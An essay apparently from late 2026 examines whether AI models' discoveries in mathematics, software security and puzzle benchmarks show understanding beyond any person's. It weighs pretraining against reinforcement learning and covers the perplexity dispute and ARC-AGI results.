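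One discovery concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip of complex numbers with real parts from 0 to 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places them all on the centre line. Previously, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that there are none with a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8. The number of primes up to x can therefore differ from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For primes up to 10²⁴, that is about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

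This proof seems to be mostly a new combination. Leech and colleagues note that it runs to 199 pages and includes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They quote one early verdict on its originality as "nothing much". Yet the number theorist Frank Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. A combination can evidently be very hard to find even when its parts are familiar. Being able to list the parts afterwards doesn't mean a short set of hints would have been enough to find the proof.

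The Unique Games Conjecture looks more like a case of new tools. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, guaranteeing even slightly better answers than the standard methods give would require solving problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known method always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that this is essentially the limit for fast methods.

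OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in October. Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. His *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) announces a talk she later gave on the proof. Her judgement is credible because she knows which tools people had tried. Among these cases, it is the strongest evidence against the idea that models succeed only when experts would have needed just a few hints.

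In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called the most important result of the year so far in computational complexity. The result concerns two formulas, the determinant and the permanent, that differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute, but the proofs show that every method of computing the permanent by addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came the same month. Finding one lucky example can't prove either result, because the first rules out every fast method and the second rules out every misplaced zero. They therefore fit Gowers's picture of a patient search less easily than the unit distance result does.

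### Finding flaws in software

Outside mathematics, the best-documented increase in discoveries is in software security. METR counted publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39, and another 9 came from groups that work with AI. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the number rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026.

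It is harder to argue that a software flaw had already been published than that a mathematical idea had. The code was public, but a new entry in a vulnerability database is supposed to describe a flaw that nobody had disclosed. Attackers may have known about some of the flaws without disclosing them. People more often dispute how much the discoveries matter. In cURL, 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities marked as found by AI were of low severity. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited also rose much more slowly than the number disclosed, although exploitation can lag months or years behind discovery.

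These finds depend on breadth less obviously than the unit distance proof does. Anthropic's engineers gave Mythos a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program", and some engineers with no security training had a working attack by the next morning. The model had expertise those engineers lacked, but a professional code auditor would have had much of it too. Auditors lack the time to read every line of every program with the same care. METR suggests the increase may simply reflect how much money people have spent on the search.

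### Breadth and persistence

The cases differ in how they go beyond what any person understands:

| Case | Wider than any person | Better than every person | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Partly, since it joined two fields that some people know | On this problem, yes | Yes, though mostly from known parts |
| The 372 results | Yes | Probably, at solving open problems across mathematics | Yes |
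| Unique Games | Not clearly | On this problem, yes | Yes, including the method |
| Software flaws | Not clearly | Not shown against the best auditors | Yes, though many flaws are minor |

All four are new, so Patel's remark of April 2025 no longer holds. But people chose the problems and programs, so they asked the questions that Tabarrok had joked nobody was asking. In the case Patel imagined, by contrast, someone notices a cure without having set out to look for it, which is closer to what Gwern's loop would do. A model working from a list of Erdős's problems is given exactly what to prove, but Swanson had no such list when he compared research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's disease.

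Breadth and persistence are hard to separate because each makes the other more useful. A model that didn't know about class field towers would have had to invent them, however long it worked. A model that knew about them but stopped after the first obvious attempt would only have recovered Erdős's bound. Combinatorialists were persistent too, but for 80 years most of their effort went into trying to prove a false statement.

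Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result in the October release took three hours and between 1 and 20 million tokens, at a cost of roughly $100 to $1,000. Someone who read 60,000 words a day would need between two weeks and eight months to read that much text. Mathematicians have put more effort than this into many famous problems, so persistence alone can't explain the model's success. Some results took far more computation. OpenAI says that its zeta function result didn't come from the standard procedure. Its earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, used 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars, according to *Scientific American*.

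Breadth and persistence together don't always succeed. METR looked at seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including a chess program, a text compression method and a contest to train a small language model quickly. As of August 2026, it had found no clear acceleration in progress on any of them, even though people had used a great many tokens on some. METR notes that labs may be keeping such improvements to themselves. Models may also be less suited to these problems.

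A more direct test would compare two models that differ only in their training data. One could train on everything and the other on the same text without algebraic number theory, and both could get equal time on the unit distance problem. If only the broader model succeeded, its breadth of knowledge would be the reason. Giving that model less and less time would show how much the proof depended on persistence.

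## How much comes from the text, and how much from later training?

The models that settled open problems in mathematics went through pretraining on text and then reinforcement learning, and they computed for a long time on each problem. The proofs show what these three steps can achieve together. Someone who doubts that training on text can give a model understanding beyond any person's could therefore accept every proof and credit reinforcement learning.

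Reinforcement learning may build abilities that the base model lacks, or it may only make the model do reliably what the base model did occasionally. Pachocki leans towards the second view. He writes that developers' other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, the discoveries come mostly from the written record.

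### Counting rare successes

A base model that solves a problem only now and then should get there if it tries often enough. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of tries, on average, has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries and a 99 per cent chance in 500. Reinforcement learning could greatly raise the model's score on a single try just by making that rare success common.

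A benchmark score averages pass@k over many problems, so the ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem on a single try. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 per cent chance on 60 per cent of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one try per problem, the trained model scores 54 per cent and the base model 5. The base model catches up at 18 tries, and at 64 it leads by 96 per cent to 60. The trained model is more useful in practice, even though the base model can solve more of the problems given enough tries.

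In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossing in practice. They compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions across several model families, training methods and benchmarks in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained versions did better than the base models with one try but worse with many. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained versions used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning came from the base model and stayed within its limits. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions from a stronger model, did add new patterns of reasoning.

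Later training could reduce the number of problems a model can solve. A model's probabilities always add up to one, so making the usual successful methods more likely makes the others less likely overall. A method that the base model tried once in 100 attempts might come up once in 10,000 afterwards, and some unusual problem may have required it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also describes reinforcement learning as constraining what models can do.

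*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level word problems that a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead sampled from the base model, it was right 23.5 per cent of the time on a single try and solved all 29 problems within 64 tries. Much of the improvement from short training also came from formatting. For instance, a grading program that looks for the answer in one place will reject a correct solution that puts it elsewhere.

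That is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a score without adding much ability. But the base model already solved these problems on nearly one try in four, so they are a weak test of whether training can produce solutions that the base model rarely finds.

Pass@k can also overstate a base model's ability. If bad reasoning reaches the right number once in 100 tries, 64 tries will produce at least one "success" 47 per cent of the time. A program that has to pass a set of tests is much harder to get right by luck, so the programming results are the more convincing part of Yue and colleagues' study.

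A deeper difficulty is that a base model "can", in a sense, solve any problem. A language model sampled at a temperature of 1 gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited tries it would eventually write any proof. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a trillion tries. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on each step to 95 per cent, the model will complete the proof 13 per cent of the time. Training has only made familiar steps more reliable, but the model can now write a proof that nobody could in practice have obtained by sampling the base model. For long proofs like this, the difference between bringing out an ability and creating one becomes less clear.

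### What longer training adds

Some researchers think the trained models in these comparisons hadn't trained for long enough. In *ProRL* (2025), which *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* cites, Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, including problems that the base model fails no matter how many times it tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for choosing the order or difficulty of the training problems so that the model is ready for each one.

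To see why a curriculum might matter, it helps to look at how the training works. In one common approach, the model attempts a problem several times, and the training software compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average. The software makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If every attempt fails, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries will succeed at least once in about 15 per cent of groups of 16 attempts. If it succeeds once in a million tries, that falls to about one group in 62,500.

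Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,024 tries, which gives it very little to learn from. But it will solve a two-step problem of the same kind one time in four. If practice on two-step problems raises its reliability to 80 per cent a step, it will solve the ten-step problem 11 per cent of the time, which is often enough to start training on ten-step problems directly. Each stage uses only successes that the model can already reach, but after several stages it can solve problems that the base model almost never solved.

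The 2026 experiment on Qwen found some support for this. Sustained training produced a modest gain in reasoning on top of the much larger formatting effect. The researchers also identified a small set of internal features that the model used for arithmetic reasoning. Removing these features substantially reduced its accuracy in mathematics, but adding them directly to the base model recovered only a small fraction of the gain from reinforcement learning. We would expect it to recover more if training had merely activated a skill the base model already had.

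The evidence supports Pachocki's view best for short training on problems that the base model sometimes solves. The support is weaker for long training on hard problems, which is closer to what the leading developers do. Results from a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning school mathematics are also weak evidence about models that work on open conjectures.

### The case for learning from experience

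David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI can't get far past people by learning from text and must learn from experience to do so. By "experience" they mean data that a system generates by acting and observing what happens. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. A stronger system also generates better experience, while a fixed body of text stays the same.

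Their precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that began with the rules of chess or Go and learned by playing against itself. It used no human games, so it wasn't limited by human play, and it found strategies that changed how people play. Physics World reports that Silver was instrumental in developing it, and that he compares today's training to a student cramming for an exam and learning from experience to a baby exploring the world.

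Silver and Sutton also object to using human judgement as the reward. If an expert scores each answer by how good it looks, a model can't learn strategies that the expert undervalues. They want rewards to come from consequences, so that a system learns from whether a cake tasted good instead of from someone's opinion of the recipe. In the case of the unit distance problem, most experts believed Erdős's conjecture, so a rater might well have marked down an attempt to refute it as a waste of time, whereas a proof checker would accept a correct counterexample.

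In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and testing them against the world. Without such tests, Silver and Sutton write, even a sophisticated system will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

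In a talk, *AI Creativity and Discovery*, Sutton argues that generative AI can produce something new or something good, but rarely both. He says discovery requires generating many possibilities (variation), finding out which of them work (evaluation), and keeping the best (selective retention). Reinforcement learning and some kinds of search do all three, but ordinary training on examples does not. In another talk, *The future of AI* (2026), he says that learning from experience will be much more powerful because it lets a system continually gain new knowledge.

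Parts of this case are weaker now than when it was made. In 2025 Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", but OpenAI's pretraining loss then fell several times faster in 2026 than before. They also wrote that existing human data can't capture new theorems. Existing data doesn't contain the finished theorem, but most of the ideas behind the unit distance proof were already in print.

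Sutton's account of discovery is harder to fault, but it leaves a larger role for text than he suggests. A pretrained model can supply the variation by writing many attempts, and a proof checker can keep those that pass. This repeated sampling with a filter needs no reinforcement learning. His argument shows that a predictor needs something outside itself to tell good ideas from bad, but it doesn't rule out that the good ideas come from text.

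### Why experience needs a starting point

AlphaZero could learn Go from nothing because even when two programs place stones at random, one of them wins, and both can learn from the result. In most intellectual work, random attempts almost never succeed. Microsoft's model chooses each token from 200,019 options, so the chance of writing one particular 20-token answer at random is about one in 10¹⁰⁶. A reinforcement learner that started there would in practice never receive a reward. If pretraining raises the probability of each correct token to 80 per cent, the model gets the whole answer right about once in 87 tries, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

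Silver and Sutton's own best example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which they describe as the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Human proofs were only about one in a thousand of the total, but this ratio is a poor measure of their importance, because without them AlphaProof might have taken far longer to find its first proofs worth learning from.

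Silver and Sutton largely accept this. They grant that programs like AlphaZero never moved from closed games to the open-ended problems of the real world, and that human data gave language models their breadth. They also expect that a little human data may enable a lot of independent learning. They disagree with Pachocki mainly about whether text supplies most of a system's intelligence or just enough to get it started.

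The answer probably differs between fields. In mathematics, a computer can check millions of attempts at little expense, so a model can learn a great deal from experience beyond what it read. In medicine, even Swanson's simple suggestion about fish oil took a clinical trial to test. When each observation takes weeks and costs a lot, a system has to get more of what it knows from text.

Later training also draws on the written record more than the word "experience" implies. When a developer trains a model on mathematics problems with known answers, people wrote the problems and usually worked out the answers. The model generates its own attempts, but human knowledge determines which problems it practises on and which attempts earn a reward.

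### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, a dispute over how to limit AI's abilities led OpenAI and Anthropic to publish figures relevant to how much the text and later training each contribute. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability. Such limits require a way to measure capability, and Pachocki had proposed perplexity eight days earlier.

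His case rests on what OpenAI's models became able to do as their loss fell, starting with GPT-3.5's fluent conversation, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The groundbreaking mathematics came at a loss of about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, as overfeed.news reports. But Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

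Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it is a flawed basis for a limit. Part of his evidence is a comparison between loss and Anthropic's own index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
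|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model without o3's training in reasoning, predicted text better than any of the others but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

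Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains by thinking at length. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity, so if a model needs an hour of reasoning to solve a problem, its loss doesn't reflect that ability.

Kaplan's other objections are more about capping loss than about what models can do. Developers could change the loss by adjusting how they train or test a model, and a cap would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how little a high loss can mean. If a model gives the letter Z zero probability, the first Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite, but the model could still be brilliant at everything else. The two companies' losses can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own code.

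OpenAI's curve shows almost no change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so Mowshowitz credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later training and the move to reasoning models. This may go somewhat too far, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that the published figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokens each cover more text, they are harder to predict, which could hide real improvement. The test also used only a small amount of text.

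The timing of progress suggests the same conclusion, though. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist later analyzed the companies separately and found that progress sped up about twofold at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to the coding agents that now help to develop new models, and the dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

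None of these figures shows whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or brings out ones the base model already has. The score would rise at a constant loss whether GPT-4o's base model could already solve o3's problems once in 1,000 tries or couldn't solve them at all.

Pretraining has also become important again. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's loss improving from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a huge leap by GPT-6.2. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 showed a sharp fall in loss and a clear gain in capability over Fable 5.2. Because pretraining and later training were both improving when the recent mathematical discoveries were made, it is hard to credit the discoveries to either one.

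Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* is the most direct attempt to separate the two. He took 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a straight-line formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. He measured the loss on text and code newer than any of the models' training data, and adjusted for their different tokenizers. Among models that predicted text equally well, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 per cent of that improvement (with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent) didn't depend on better prediction.

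Ivanov doubts the estimate necessarily applies to the leading companies' private models. He got similar results with web text and code, which weakens the objection that newer models look better on OpenAI's measure only because they train on more code. But human writing accounts for only part of the other half of the pace, because developers also lower a model's loss by improving its design or using more computation on the same text.

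## Is broad knowledge a substitute for deep reasoning?

A sceptic can accept every proof the models have produced and still object that the models have simply met more kinds of problem than any person has, whether by reading text or by practising with rewards. On this view, they match experts by recalling something similar and would reason poorly about anything unfamiliar.

François Chollet, then at Google, set out the idea behind this objection before chatbots were common. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice, so with unlimited training data an experimenter can "buy" as much of it as they like. In rough form:

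intelligence ≈ skill gained on unfamiliar tasks / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two players each win 90 per cent of the time at a new card game, but one needed ten practice games and the other ten million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

In people, skill is usually a good sign of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it. Chollet points out that this inference fails for a machine that became equally strong another way. A model could match specialists in every field because its training covered nearly everything they get asked, and still learn slowly in any field the training missed. Rewording benchmark questions can't rule this out, because the type of problem stays familiar. A better test uses simple tasks of a kind that nobody has written about.

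### Puzzles designed to defeat practice

Chollet's paper introduced such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the second grid in each pair follows from the first by a hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, closed outlines might be filled with yellow in the second grid while open ones stay empty, so the solver has to notice the difference between inside and outside. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects and geometry.

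ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses rules with more steps than the original test. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the original. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent.

Some of that improvement may come from training on puzzles like those in the tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run contests on these tests, describes the method in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on its next benchmark. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of the rules a tester is likely to think of. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini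 3, the model's reasoning correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

A result from the foundation's 2026 contest also suggests that practice on puzzles helps a lot. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. The previous year's winner scored about 24 per cent on the private puzzles. A model that small can hold very little of the written record, so broad knowledge can't explain its score.

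Even so, this kind of practice gives models more than stored answers, since the official puzzles are private and each has its own rule. Broad reading alone doesn't seem to be enough. According to the foundation's paper, base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, more than six years after its release, and scores rose only once models could reason at length before answering.

### Games without instructions

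ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small computer games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, then presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make the games unlike existing ones. They also compared the games with each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

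One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played it when it could write and run code. Astra began with a program for finding its way around, added rules for combat, and then modeled how the patrols moved. Another of its programs compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

The score for a level depends on how many moves it takes:

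level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of moves a typical successful person needed and a is the number the model needed. If a person took 10 moves, a model that took 20 scores 25 per cent and one that took 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a model that needs fewer moves than the person gets a small, capped bonus. Ten members of the public tried every game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished all its levels on their first attempt.

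At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1 per cent. Then scores rose very quickly:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
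| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels of one game with the adapted setup. No leading model had got past the first level of that game under the standard setup.

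Some of the early failure was therefore forgetting, much as a person would struggle if they forgot their own thinking after every move. But better support didn't help in every game. In the foundation's paper, special software raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at zero on another game. The foundation doesn't treat these scores as a measure of the model's own intelligence, because the researchers who built such software had seen a few of the games.

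The results on learning within a game are strong evidence against the sceptic. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline counts only people who completed the level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model learns how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people even after they learned to win.

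Counting moves leaves out how much money each game takes. GPT-6 Astra's standard run cost about $26,000. If that covered one pass through the 55 games in the test set, each game cost roughly $475. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each they finished. But cost depends heavily on the system. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), a system built on an openly available model scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using a single graphics card for nine hours. It never trained on the test games. Its agents wrote down each rule they had confirmed and each idea they had ruled out, then consulted those files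 as they played.

Whether models learn faster than people depends on when we start counting experience. The best models now learn faster than most people if we count only from the start of the game. But people are far more efficient if we also count pretraining, which gives a model thousands of lifetimes of reading, and whatever reinforcement learning has taught it about exploring and testing ideas. Chollet's definition includes that earlier experience, so matching the human move count doesn't fully meet it. The shorter count matters more for judging what a finished model can understand. When a physicist quickly learns the subject of a new project, we don't discount her understanding because she has years of training.

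The games are also narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a benchmark built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. ARC Prize itself says that Astra's success isn't proof of general AI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed that Astra built symbolic models of the games. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the robustness of this ability the key question and expects it to be weaker on open-ended tasks.

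### Right answers from the wrong model

A system can predict a subject well and still have a poor grasp of it. The orbit experiment by Mullainathan and his colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested for this directly. Its network learned to predict positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, but the researchers could extract only incorrect laws of gravity from it. Newton's law had produced every orbit:

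F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

The force F depends on the two masses and the distance r between them, and G is a constant. To test whether the network relied on anything like this law, the researchers briefly trained it to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. A student who had learned the orbits through Newton's law would find this easy, but the network did badly. The incorrect laws were short formulas that matched its answers.

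They also gave three leading language models of 2025, including o3, some of the forces and asked each model to supply the rest. The answers again fitted the wrong formulas, even though the models had certainly read Newton's law many times, so knowing a law and recognising when to use it are evidently separate abilities.

The experiment on the specially trained network shows that a network can predict almost perfectly without having learned the underlying law, but it is weaker evidence against deep reasoning than it may seem. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, because the shape of an orbit and the timing of a planet's motion along it are enough to predict where the planet will be. The network was trained only to predict positions, so nothing in its training required more than Kepler knew. The small network that learned modular addition did find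 a general method, but weight decay constantly pushed it toward a compact one. A short burst of further training is also only one way of looking inside a network, and it may miss useful information stored in another form.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues looked for a similar gap between explaining an idea and using it. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chooses a word that doesn't rhyme, then correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme.

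The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to recognise examples of the concept, write new ones, and edit text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They scaled the failure rate so that 0 means no mistakes and 1 means no better than chance. The rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. For a yes-or-no question, where guessing is right half the time, a rate of 0.55 means about 72 per cent correct.

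This bears on understanding as the ability both to explain a subject and to handle new cases. Asking people for definitions is a useful test because someone who can state a definition usually has some idea how to apply it. A model's training data may contain the same definition thousands of times, so reciting it is much weaker evidence that the model can apply it. However, students also recite definitions they can't apply, and the study didn't measure how often people do so on the same tasks. The seven models all date from early 2025 or before, and most answered without extended reasoning. A model that wrote out each line's last word and checked it against the rhyme scheme would catch the mistake in the poem, and GPT-4o could already identify its own rhyme as wrong. The study's results are therefore a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 apply definitions, but stating a definition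 is still weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

### The dispute over long puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that even reasoning models fail once a problem gets complicated enough. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles that can grow without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes

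2ⁿ − 1 moves

so 5 disks need 31 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at medium lengths, but beyond a certain size both failed completely. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He pointed out that the largest Hanoi puzzles required more output than the models could produce, so a model that knew the method would still fail. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross under rules about who may be left with whom, had no solution. Under those rules, a boat that holds three cannot get six or more pairs across, but the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for not solving these puzzles. When Lawsen asked for a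 short program to print the Hanoi moves, rather than a full list of them, several models succeeded with 15 disks.

Lawsen later described his comment as partly a joke and acknowledged mistakes in it. The impossible puzzles are a flaw in the original study, but output limits explain only part of the collapse. At ten tokens a move, a 10-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 the models could use, yet they were already failing at around 10 disks.

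Small slips could account for much of the rest. A solver that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will finish 8 disks, which takes 255 moves, only about 8 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it will finish 10 disks 36 per cent of the time and 15 disks practically never. People would also make mistakes in a thousand moves by hand, and we wouldn't conclude they didn't understand the puzzle. Writing a program avoids the problem because the solver states the method once and a computer carries it out.

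The hardest result for the models' defenders to explain is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains many worked Hanoi solutions but few river crossings of that size. Output limits and accumulated errors don't explain the difference well, and Chollet's objection would predict it. But the study is now weak evidence of a permanent limit on reasoning. A model has since written the 199-page proof about the zeros of the zeta function, which no system could have done if it lost track of its argument after a few hundred steps.

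### Choosing what to try

Wrong answers to proofs and puzzles can usually be detected. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks like these and on open-ended work. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly says that reasoning models can automate a field when the base model has enough knowledge of it and there is exact feedback on whether an answer is correct.

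Research takes judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, and models still seem weak at this. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would do as well as that model about 4 per cent of the time, and because several models were tested, the chance that at least one would do so by luck is higher. Newer models didn't do better. Sarah Wang reran the test that November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The test is small and covers one young field in which experts often disagree, but the same models did much worse on it than they do in mathematics.

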